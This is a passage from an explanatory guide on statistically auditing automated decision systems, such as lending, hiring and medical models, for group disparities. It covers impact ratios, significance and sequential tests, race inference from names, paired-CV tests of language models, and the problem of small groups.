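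Feedback can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends a video and initially underestimates one group's interest in it. The underestimate disappeared as the site received accurate new information about users' interests. When the site instead learned only from users it had shown the video to, its predictions for one group stayed poor for much longer. They eventually improved because random noise sometimes led the site to show the video to members of that group.

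Most of the evidence for feedback loops comes from simulations like these, whose results depend on assumptions about how people and records respond to decisions. Field data support individual steps of the loop. Kozodoi and colleagues used loans granted at random to confirm that tests on accepted borrowers are misleading, and Aldridge and colleagues report that complaints from historically underserved parts of New York have fewer recorded findings of defects. But none of these researchers followed a live system through repeated retraining to see whether a minority's disadvantage grew.

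### Exploring on purpose

As the noise that helped the simulated website suggests, one remedy is to make some decisions in order to learn from them. Suppose the bank that saw 11 defaults among its 80 minority borrowers now lends to 100 minority applicants chosen at random. By its own estimate, it would expect to lose about £8,750 in total, but at the true default rate it would make £10,000 on average. If ten of the new borrowers default, the combined default rate is 21 out of 180, or 11.7 per cent, and the bank resumes lending. One more default would leave the estimate just above 12 per cent, so a trial of this size may still fail to correct the error.

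Exploration can be targeted rather than random. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) presents a model that ranks job applicants by their predicted chance of being hired plus an allowance for uncertainty. Of two applicants with the same predicted chance, the model ranks the one with the less certain prediction higher. The allowance shrinks as outcomes for similar people accumulate. The paper compares this model with a standard one and with human recruiters, using a large US company's records of applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science.

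| Who or what chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model had a hiring rate five percentage points lower than the standard model's, but it still far outperformed the recruiters. It also raised the Black and Hispanic share when the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and sex from it.

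The company did not use either model to make decisions, so the models' hiring rates are estimates. For applicants who never got an interview, Li and colleagues inferred the outcomes from the results of similar applicants who did. These estimates could be wrong if recruiters had noticed something about the applicants that was not in the data, but this is less likely because stricter recruiters did not pick better candidates than lenient ones. Being hired is also an imperfect label, because it reflects the interviewers' judgement, including any bias.

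The ethics of exploration depend largely on who is harmed by a mistake. An unsuccessful interview wastes a few hours, but a borrower who defaults on an experimental loan may end up with debts and a lower credit score. Extra patrols expose residents to police scrutiny, which Lum and Isaac note is linked to worse mental and physical health. A lottery also treats people with identical files differently, which is easier to defend if it only grants loans the bank would otherwise have refused than if it also denies loans the bank would otherwise have granted. The bank could exclude the applicants it considers riskiest, but then it wouldn't learn whether they would have repaid.

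### Why audits inherit the blind spot

An auditor who uses only observed outcomes is missing the same data as the model. If the bank has refused every minority applicant, there are no new repayments to compare. Partial refusal can be more misleading. Suppose the bank lends only to the minority applicants with the highest scores, and 10 per cent of them default, the same as in the majority. A comparison of default rates shows no gap, even if the bank has turned away many others who would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a system trained to close the gap among accepted people can learn to hide the true gap by choosing whom to accept. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), most methods for making predictions fair do not adjust for missing outcomes.

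An auditor can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but must then allow for their errors. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if the measured gap in repayment rates and the false gap created by prediction errors are each at most two percentage points, the true gap is at most four. The auditor can estimate the false gap from accepted borrowers by giving more weight to those who resemble refused applicants. This estimate is impossible for kinds of applicants the bank has never accepted, and unreliable for kinds it has rarely accepted. The researchers' algorithm therefore encourages exploration. Randomly approved loans can help the auditor as well as the lender, provided the bank records which loans were approved at random and how likely each applicant was to get one.

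## Methods for auditing outputs while a system is in use

To audit a live system, an organisation logs each decision with the person's group, chooses a measure, and tests whether the gap between groups on that measure is larger than chance would explain. It also decides what will happen if it is. It should choose the measure and the test before looking at the results, because an auditor who tries several measures can often find one that looks reassuring.

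The log needs to cover rejections as well as approvals, with the inputs, score, cut-off and model version for each decision. It also needs separate entries for each stage of a process. Suppose that screening software sends 60 per cent of majority applicants and 45 per cent of minority applicants to interview, and that interviewers then hire 30 per cent of the majority candidates they see and 40 per cent of the minority candidates. In both groups, 18 per cent of applicants get a job, so the final hiring rates don't show that the software selected the two groups at different rates.

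### The four-fifths rule and a significance test

Suppose the software selected 600 of 1,000 majority applicants and 90 of 200 minority applicants. The selection rates are 60 and 45 per cent, and the impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule appears in *Information on impact* (2010), part of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines, which date from 1978. According to OPM, the US government's personnel office, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 concluded that the guidelines are unlawful, but the calculation is useful whatever its legal standing.

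A significance test compares the gap with the differences that chance alone would produce. Across both groups, the software selected 690 of 1,200 people, or 57.5 per cent. If everyone had that same chance of selection, the typical chance difference between the groups would be the denominator here:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.575 × 0.425 × (1/1,000 + 1/200)) = 0.15 / 0.038 ≈ 3.9

By convention, a z above 1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance would produce a z of 3.9 or more, in either direction, less than once in 10,000 audits.

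The ratio and the test can give different results. If the employer had selected 60 of 100 majority applicants and 9 of 20 minority applicants, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be only 1.2. If it had selected 6,000 of 10,000 majority applicants and 5,500 of 10,000 minority applicants, the ratio would be 0.92, above the 0.8 threshold, but z would be 7.2. Under the EEOC's text, a ratio below 0.8 may not constitute adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may constitute adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agency may consider results from a longer period.

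The ratio is error-prone when used alone. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed that the ratio can often indicate a disparity where none exists and miss real ones. For example, if everyone in two groups of 50 has a 50 per cent chance of selection, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A lender that approves 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another passes with a ratio of 0.92, although it refuses the second group five times as often.

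### Waiting for outcomes

An auditor can calculate selection rates as soon as the system has made its decisions, but comparing error rates requires knowing what happened afterwards. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

When outcomes take time to appear, an audit can find a gap between groups that does not exist. Suppose that 10 per cent of borrowers in both groups eventually default, half of them in the first year and half in the second. If the majority's loans are two years old and the minority's are one year old, the recorded default rates will be 10 and 5 per cent. The auditor should therefore compare loans of the same age, so the results always describe the system as it was some time ago. An early sign, such as a missed first payment, is available sooner but may predict default better in one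 group than in the other.

Some organisations can pay to collect outcome data. A hospital, for instance, can pay specialists to re-read a random sample of the scans that its software classified as healthy.

### Inferring group membership from names and addresses

The log often does not record which group each person belongs to. US lenders generally may not require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race, yet they must show that they do not discriminate. Regulators have therefore used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that the method supported a $98 million fine against a car lender.

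BISG starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group. It takes these shares from a US census list, which covers surnames that occur at least 100 times, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). The method multiplies each share by the proportion of that group who live in the applicant's neighbourhood, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If 70 per cent of people with a surname belong to the minority, but majority members are three times as likely to live in the neighbourhood, the two products are in the ratio 0.7 × 1 to 0.3 × 3. The applicant then has a 44 per cent chance of belonging to the minority. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is not true when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

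In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) took a version that also uses first names and tested it on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. It was right for 81 per cent of voters, but it labelled almost a third of Black voters as White. Its Black labels were correct 74 per cent of the time, and its White labels 86 per cent.

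Errors like these mix the groups together. Suppose that the employer with selection rates of 60 and 45 per cent has to infer group membership, and that 86 per cent of its "majority" labels and 74 per cent of its "minority" labels are right. If the mistakes are unrelated to selection, the measured rates are

- majority: 0.86 × 60 + 0.14 × 45 = 57.9 per cent
- minority: 0.74 × 45 + 0.26 × 60 = 48.9 per cent

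The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so an employer that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

Mistakes in inferring people's group can inflate the measured gap in approval rates when they are related to the decision. Chen, Kallus and colleagues imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 majority and 30 minority residents, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70 per cent for the majority and 30 per cent for the minority, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns each person to the group most common in their neighbourhood labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as majority and everyone in the poor one as minority, and so measures a gap of 100 points.

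The researchers' alternative is to count each person partly in both groups, so that a resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a majority member and 0.3 of a minority member. In their example this recovers the true gap of 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbours alike regardless of group. If the lender approved 15 of the 30 minority residents in the rich neighbourhood, the true gap would be 55 points and the weighted estimate 34. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, show that with two groups, weighting always understates a gap that persists among people with the same surname and address. In North Carolina, weighting put the gap between Black and White voters' rates of registration as Democrats at 24.1 percentage points, but the true gap was 54.6.

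Their own method gave 48.5 points. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other recorded characteristics. That is reasonable for party registration, but it fails if the decision-maker reacts to the names themselves, as a biased reader of CVs might.

An auditor usually can't tell whether the errors have made the estimated gap too large or too small. Xin and colleagues linked the voters to average car insurance premiums for their area, age and sex. By stated race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters and $2.04 higher for Asian voters. With inferred race, the first gap grew to $3.42 and the second shrank to $1.77. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured approval gap by up to 43 per cent. Auditors can avoid inferring applicants' group by asking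 them to state it voluntarily or by surveying a sample of them, although the people who answer may not be representative. Otherwise, auditors can report the full range of gaps consistent with the names and addresses.

### Continuous monitoring

A system that passes its first audit may not stay fair, because developers update models and applicants change. Auditors can repeat the test every month, but this makes false alarms more likely. If the system is fair, each test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and twelve independent tests have a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one.

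An auditor who tests a system every month can limit the overall risk of a false alarm by making each test stricter. The auditor could allow a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent in the first month and halve it every month after that, which keeps the total below 5 per cent however long the monitoring lasts. By the twelfth month, however, the auditor would need evidence so strong that chance would produce it only about once in 80,000 tests.

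Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, replace the monthly tests with one that runs continuously. They imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system is unfair. In the employer's case, the auditor pairs each minority applicant with a majority applicant, and after each pair

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (majority decision − minority decision))

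A decision is 1 for a selection and 0 for a rejection. The stake, λ, is the share of her wealth that the gambler bets, and she must choose it before seeing the pair. A positive stake is a bet that the system favours the majority, and a negative one is a bet that it favours the minority. With λ at 0.3, four pairs might go like this:

| Majority applicant | Minority applicant | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
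|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Rejected | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| Selected | Selected | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| Rejected | Selected | 0.7 | 0.91 |
| Selected | Rejected | 1.3 | 1.18 |

If the system selects both groups at the same rate, the gambler's gains and losses balance on average, whatever stakes she chooses. By Ville's inequality, her wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. An alarm set at that level therefore keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent over the whole life of the system, even if someone checks the total after every applicant. An alarm set at 100 times the starting value keeps the risk to at most 1 per cent.

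With selection rates of 60 and 45 per cent, the gambler wins on 33 per cent of pairs and loses on 18 per cent. At a constant stake of 0.3, her wealth would reach 20 after about 140 pairs on average, although luck could make the wait much shorter or longer. A real auditor doesn't know the best stake, so Chugg and colleagues' algorithm starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each pair based on earlier results, which takes extra time. Halving the gap between the selection rates roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it.

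Few systems have a gap of exactly zero, so this test would eventually raise an alarm over a trivial gap. To tolerate a gap of, say, two percentage points, the auditor runs two bets, one in each direction, and subtracts 0.02 from the difference in each pair. Each bet must reach 40 times its starting stake, because there are two chances of a false alarm.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. At a given false-alarm rate, betting almost always detected unfair models soonest. Conventional tests with no correction for repetition were occasionally faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50 per cent. Betting also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. However, it may miss a gap that opens and then closes. It can use each minority applicant only once, so detection takes longer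 when the group is small. As with any method, error rates can't be compared until outcomes are known.

An outside auditor may have no access to live decisions and have to send the system test cases. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) applies a similar approach to this situation, drawing cases one at a time from a fixed pool and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. If a system returns a score as well as a decision, the auditor can test both. But a gap in average scores is not the same as a gap in decisions, so the paper treats tests on scores as substitutes for exact checks of the rule.

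### Paired-input tests

An auditor cannot tell from a gap in selection rates alone whether the software favours one group or the groups' applications differ. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with a language model's ratings of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. White applicants had a higher selection rate than Black and Hispanic applicants at one cut-off and a lower rate at a higher cut-off. The estimates were imprecise, and real differences in qualifications could have explained the gaps.

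A paired-input test removes those differences by giving the system two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other explicit signs. To check that these signs worked, they asked the models to state the race and sex of the invented applicants. The answers usually matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time.

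For yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs with different results reveal anything. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, created 24,024 pairs of CVs for real job adverts, with a typically White name on one and a typically Black name on the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, selected only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

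(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The gap in selection rates is 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. Each advert supplied four pairs, which are not fully independent, so the researchers also checked the result by resampling whole adverts.

Paired inputs avoid several problems with live data. The auditor assigns group membership instead of inferring it, does not need to wait for outcomes, and can create thousands of minority applications even if few real ones arrive. However, the test detects only some kinds of bias. Gaebler and colleagues point out that software that deletes names before scoring would pass a name-swap test even if it responded to other signs of group membership in the text. The test would also miss bias that arises without direct use of group membership, like that in the health care algorithm that Obermeyer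 and colleagues studied. Nor would it detect bias caused by thin credit files, because changing the name on a file leaves the credit history the same.

### Searching for groups that nobody named

The methods so far require the auditor to choose which groups to compare. A problem may affect only people with a particular combination of traits, but there are soon too many combinations to check. Ten yes-or-no traits define 59,048 subgroups, since each trait can be present, absent or ignored. Testing them all at the 5 per cent level would produce nearly 3,000 false alarms even if the system were fair.

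*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) describes a more efficient search, adapted from methods for finding unfair exam questions. Suppose that software marks essays and the auditor also has the correct marks. FairTree calculates the error on each essay and subtracts the average error from each. It then sorts the essays by a feature such as the writer's age and keeps a running total of the adjusted errors. If age makes no difference, the total stays near zero. If the software marks down everyone under 15, the total falls steadily until that age and then rises back to zero. When the total moves further from zero than chance would explain, FairTree splits the essays at the turning point and repeats the search within each part.

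A second running total, of squared errors, picks up groups whose predictions are erratic but not too high or too low on average. Separating the two kinds of error helps diagnose the cause. Erratic predictions may mean there were too few training cases, while consistent errors in one direction may point to a poorly fitting model or faulty labels.

In Debelak's simulations, the method almost always found a problem that affected only boys writing on one topic. When the software marked down one topic and boys and girls preferred different topics, the method identified the topic alone as the cause in only about two-thirds of cases. An older tool, SliceLine, found nothing at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it reported a problem in 94 per cent of samples of 100 essays that contained no real difference. With any tool, auditors should check a new subgroup against fresh decisions,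 because a search through many groups tends to pick out groups that had poor results by chance.

Multicalibration, a related method, corrects predictions as well as checking them. If a model gives people a 10 per cent risk of default, about 10 per cent of them should default, and multicalibration requires this in every subgroup of a large collection as well as overall. An algorithm looks for a subgroup where the predicted and actual rates differ, adjusts the predictions for its members, and repeats until it finds no more. For example, if 20 per cent of part-time workers under 30 with a predicted risk of 10 per cent actually default, the algorithm raises their predicted risk to 20 per cent.

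Both methods compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so neither would have revealed that the health care algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

### Responding to an alarm

Detecting a disparity does not remove it. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to publish impact ratios but, as Gaebler and colleagues note, does not require them to act on any disparity they find. An organisation that wants alarms to be acted on has to decide in advance who must respond, how quickly, and whether the system keeps running in the meantime.

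The quickest response is to change the cut-off. If the employer in the example selected six more minority applicants, the minority selection rate would rise to 48 per cent and the impact ratio to 0.8. That would satisfy the four-fifths rule but leave a gap of 12 percentage points. Closing the gap would take 30 more selections instead of six. A separate cut-off for each group may be illegal, and a new cut-off for everyone can replace one kind of error with another, as in the police face searches.

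Retraining takes longer and works only if it addresses the cause of the bias, such as a wrong target or too few cases. For a lender, collecting more cases can mean making new loans and waiting to see whether they are repaid. The retrained model needs its own audit, because a correction for one group can make results worse for another.

In the meantime, the organisation can have people review some cases. The employer rejected 110 minority applicants, few enough for a recruiter to read every file. But human review did little to correct the health care algorithm's scores, so the log should record how often reviewers overturn the system's decisions, and for which groups.

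The last resort is to withdraw the system, but whether this helps depends on what replaces it. At St George's, the admissions program had copied the selection panel's bias, so returning to the same panel would have changed little. Withdrawing a system also does nothing for the people it has already rejected. To reopen their cases, the organisation has to know who they were and why the system rejected them.

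## What an audit can detect when a group is small

A group with few cases in the training data usually has few in the audit as well, because both draw on the same applicants or patients. The group most likely to get poor predictions is therefore also the one whose gap is hardest to measure. Records used for training can't also provide a fair test, because a model can do well on cases it has learned from and still fail on new ones. If the invented bank sets aside half of its 80 minority loans for testing, it has about four defaulters to learn from and four to test on.

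### The minimum detectable gap

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Auditors often aim for 80 per cent. With selection rates near 50 per cent and a test at the 5 per cent level, the smallest gap that an audit detects with that power is about

minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The square root is the typical difference between their selection rates due to chance. The 2.8 is the 1.96 needed for significance plus a margin of 0.84, so that the difference is significant in four samples out of five.

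Suppose a minority makes up 2 per cent of 10,000 decisions, or 200 people. The formula then gives a smallest detectable gap of 2.8 × 0.036, or 10 percentage points. If the system selects half of the majority, the auditor can reliably detect a gap only when the minority's selection rate is 40 per cent or less, which is roughly the threshold for violating the four-fifths rule.

| Size of the group, out of 10,000 people | Minimum detectable gap | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
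|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.8 points | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 85% |
| 200 | 10 points | 29% |
| 50 | 20 points | 11% |
| 20 | 31 points | 7% |

Even an unlimited number of majority applicants would lower the smallest gap the audit can reliably detect only from 10 points to 9.9. Halving that gap takes four times as many minority applicants, so reliably detecting a 5-point gap takes about 800 of them.

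Comparisons of error rates are harder still, because each uses only part of the group, so an audit of a small group can reliably detect only large gaps. In the bank's table of 10,000 new applicants, the model missed 40 per cent of minority defaulters and 30 per cent of majority defaulters. The minority figure is based on only 20 people, so an audit would have only about a 16 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of that size. The gap in false positive rates is much larger, at 33 per cent against 10 per cent, and the minority figure is based on 180 applicants, so an audit would almost certainly detect it.

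When a group is very small, a test may not find a significant disadvantage even if the system refuses every member. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how many members of a group a system must refuse before a test finds one. If the system refuses half of all people, it must refuse at least nine members of a group of ten. If it refuses 90 per cent of all people, the test cannot find a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is refused. Under equal treatment, all members of a group of 35 would be refused about 2.5 per cent of the time, which is the test's significance threshold in each direction.

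Ferrara and colleagues use the normal approximation only if each group contains at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people. For smaller groups, a computer draws thousands of pairs of selection rates that are plausible given the counts, and the auditor checks whether the middle 95 per cent of the gaps between the paired rates includes zero. This method requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before anyone saw the data, and in a group of ten people that assumption can affect the result.

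Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a common shortcut, which is to flag any gap above ten points, whatever the group's size. They split the Compas data on criminal defendants into training and test sets in 20 different ways. The shortcut flagged one small group in roughly half of the splits, while their test found no significant gap in any of them. On the Adult census data, the shortcut did not flag a large group whose gap was under ten points but too consistent to be chance.

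### How often real audits are this small

Audits with too little statistical power may be common. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) simulated tests of software that predicts students' results, using the 100 to 2,000 test records typical of that field. The tests compared a model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks students, between two groups. With 500 students in each group, power reached 80 per cent only when the true AUCs differed by at least 0.1, a large difference. When one group made up only a tenth of the records, power to detect a difference of 0.1 stayed low even with 2,000 records. Some published findings that a model is fair may therefore mean only that the researchers had too little data.

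Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested *KAISEN*, an audit tool for models that predict disease, on invented patients, so their results describe the audit and not any real disparity in health care. They divided the patients by 15 characteristics and three combinations of them, which produced 78 groups. The median group had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

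The researchers' main measure was the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates, whichever was larger. A true positive rate counts only patients who have the disease, so the researchers based each minimum detectable gap on the number of patients with the disease in the smallest group. The table gives averages over 16 diseases, with gaps in percentage points.

| Patients divided by | Largest gap | Ill patients in the smallest group | Minimum detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
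|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27.4 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 18.5 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11.3 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 9.5 | 112 | 17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 3.4 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was statistically significant less often, because one racial group had only about nine ill patients. The gap by age was never significant. Roy and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model treats age groups alike, because they estimate that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more.

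Their minimum detectable gaps are too high, however, because the formula uses the smaller group's size for both groups. If the 30 ill patients in the smallest age group were compared with a very large group, the minimum would fall from 33 points to about 23, still twice the measured gap. The figures are also rough, since a gap in the disability row was significant for every disease despite being well below the supposed minimum.

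### False alarms from testing many groups

Dividing people more finely makes each group smaller and adds groups to test. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities define 2,592 subgroups. If 10,000 people were spread evenly among them, each subgroup would have fewer than four members. Larger subgroups would not prevent the false alarms that come from running thousands of tests.

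Picking out the worst result has a similar effect. When Roy and colleagues divided patients by both race and insurance, the largest gap between any two of the 14 groups averaged 70 points. The smallest group had about three ill patients, so one missed diagnosis changed its true positive rate by a third. The researchers had not planned to test these combinations and did not treat the gap as a finding.

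The simplest protection is to divide the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests. With 100 groups, each test must then meet a 0.05 per cent level. For the minority of 200 people, this raises the minimum detectable gap from 10 percentage points to about 15.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The auditor sorts the p-values, which are the probabilities of gaps at least as large arising by chance, from smallest to largest. The k-th p-value is compared with k × 0.05 divided by the number of groups. The auditor finds the last one that is low enough and flags that group and all those before it. Suppose that the five smallest p-values among 100 groups are as follows, and that no later one is low enough:

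| Position | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0025 | No |

The stricter method would flag only the first group. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits false flags in audits, but only for groups that do not overlap. An audit that tests women, people over 50 and women over 50 does not meet that condition. The proof also assumes that no group's share of the population is close to zero, so it offers the least assurance about the smallest groups.

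Some auditors multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, which keeps very small groups from being flagged. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness for small groups. If the limit on the weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 per cent of the population can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about all its members and right about everyone else. An organisation could also pass more easily by collecting less data about a group. In the researchers' experiments, the weighted measure appeared to discourage data collection.

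### Verdicts that depend on the computer

Audits of the same model on the same records can also disagree because computers round numbers differently. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept the model, records, cut-off and audit code fixed and changed how the computer carried out the calculations. Coarser rounding changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions on one type of graphics processor and 39 on another, all close to the cut-off. In the tests planned in advance, changes in arithmetic alone altered no audit verdict. When Zhang and Chu weighted the records to represent the population, one gap moved from 4.999 to just over 5 points, crossing their limit of 5.

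Companies often run models in a compressed form to save money, which can also change the model's weights and the software that runs it. These compressed set-ups had larger effects. They changed six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that a different sample could plausibly have reversed, but none of the 43 clearer verdicts and no verdict under the four-fifths rule. Zhang and Chu separated the uncertain verdicts from the clear ones after seeing the results, but the pattern held for a larger language model under a rule fixed in advance, where two of five uncertain verdicts changed and none of 15 clear ones did. There were exceptions elsewhere, including a clear verdict that changed at a different cut-off.

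The larger model shows how an audit's set-up can change its verdict without making the system fairer. The compressed version selected 54 per cent of people, compared with 45 per cent for the uncompressed version, and the gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, which passed the test. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the compressed version had a gap of 5.4 points and failed.

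Small groups are more exposed to such changes. A single altered decision moved a third of the statistics for the non-language models by more than 0.1 points. An auditor should therefore test the version the organisation runs, and retest it if the organisation changes the hardware or compresses the model.

### Pooling across time and sites

The most direct way to get more cases is to combine several periods. If the system makes 10,000 decisions in three months, the auditor needs a year to collect 800 minority cases and detect a 5-point gap reliably. With continuous tests such as the betting method, the auditor doesn't have to choose the period in advance, but still has to wait for enough minority cases while the system continues to affect people.

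Pooling also assumes that the system and its applicants stay much the same. Suppose a faulty update causes a 10-point gap in one quarter and there is no gap in the other three. An audit of the bad quarter would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Over the whole year the gap averages 2.5 points, and the chance of detecting it falls to 29 per cent.

Combining data from several sites can create a gap between groups that exists at none of them. For example, a bank might have one branch that approves 80 per cent of applicants and another that approves 20 per cent, regardless of group. If nine-tenths of majority applicants but only half of minority applicants use the first branch, the pooled approval rates are 74 per cent for the majority and 50 per cent for the minority. The auditor can avoid this by comparing the groups within each branch and averaging the gaps. The average can still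 hide a branch that treats the minority badly if another treats it unusually well.

Organisations that use the same model can pool evidence without exchanging individual records. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only each organisation's group averages, group sizes and an estimate of how much results vary. The method was tested on a model that predicts incomes, trained on Californian census data and applied to 50 other US states and territories. With limited data from each place, pooling typically halved the error in estimates of the model's accuracy for different groups. It made the estimates worse in two of the 50 places. In these tests, data from one other place was enough to improve the estimates.

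### Borrowing strength between groups

An auditor with data from only one organisation can use results for other groups to steady the estimate for a small one. A simple version is

estimate = w × group's own error rate + (1 − w) × average error rate

The weight w is closer to 1 when the group is large or when true error rates vary widely between groups. Suppose the average error rate is 20 per cent and groups' true rates typically differ from it by five points. If the model is wrong for 8 of a group's 20 members, or 40 per cent, w is 0.24 and the estimate is 25 per cent. If it is wrong for 80 of 200 members, also 40 per cent, w is 0.76 and the estimate is 35 per cent. The lender in Blattner and Nelson's model treats an imprecise credit score in much the same way.

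Khodak and colleagues' method refines this for combinations of traits. An estimate for women over 64, for example, draws on results for that group, for all women and for everyone over 64. In tests on hospital records and census data, the method was significantly more accurate than four alternatives, and the smallest groups benefited most. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that three methods that use data from other groups gave much better estimates than treating each group separately. Two of the three still needed reliable measures of uncertainty before auditors could use them.

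The drawback is that the method pulls estimates for unusual groups towards the average. If the true error rate in the group of 20 is 40 per cent, the estimate of 25 per cent hides three-quarters of the gap. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is. The method is especially likely to hide problems that affect only one combination of traits, which are the problems auditors use such small groups to find.

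Medical researchers face the same trade-off when they estimate how well a treatment works for different types of patient. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) describes simulated trials with 150 subgroup results, of which 121 matched the overall effect and 29 did not. Borrowing strength improved accuracy mainly for the 121, and it introduced bias in the other 29 that separate estimates did not have. That bias was 35 to 47 per cent lower than the bias from giving every subgroup the overall average.

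### Intervals and the burden of proof

Auditors can report a range of plausible gaps instead of a pass or a fail. With 200 minority applicants and a measured gap of 5 points, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −2 to 12 points. The system may slightly favour the minority or severely disadvantage it, so auditors should report that the question is unresolved. But somebody still has to decide whether to keep using the system, and an interval this wide lets each side cite the end it prefers.

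*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proposes setting a tolerance and checking whether the lowest plausible gap exceeds it. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points. By a simple approximation, a measured gap of 12 points among the 200 applicants has a lower bound of about 6, which is enough to certify a violation. A gap of 8 points has a lower bound of about 2, which is good evidence of a disparity, but not of one that exceeds the tolerance. A gap of 5 points is not good evidence of either.

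That standard suits a regulator who is about to impose a fine, because a false accusation can do serious harm. Tang and colleagues argue that an early-warning check should accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations. In the example of 200 people, raising the accepted false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent would increase the chance of detecting a 5-point gap from 29 to 55 per cent. The extra alarms take up investigators' time, and people may start to ignore them.

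Himmelreich and colleagues set out two rules that differ in who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a model must be at least 70 per cent accurate for every group. Under the "optimist's" rule, it passes unless the data show accuracy below 70 per cent for some group. Under the "pessimist's" rule, it fails unless the data show accuracy above 70 per cent for every group. If the model is correct for 12 of a group's 20 members, the plausible range for its accuracy in that group is about 42 to 78 per cent, so it passes the optimist's rule but fails the pessimist's. To pass the pessimist's rule, it would have to be correct for at least 17 of the 20.

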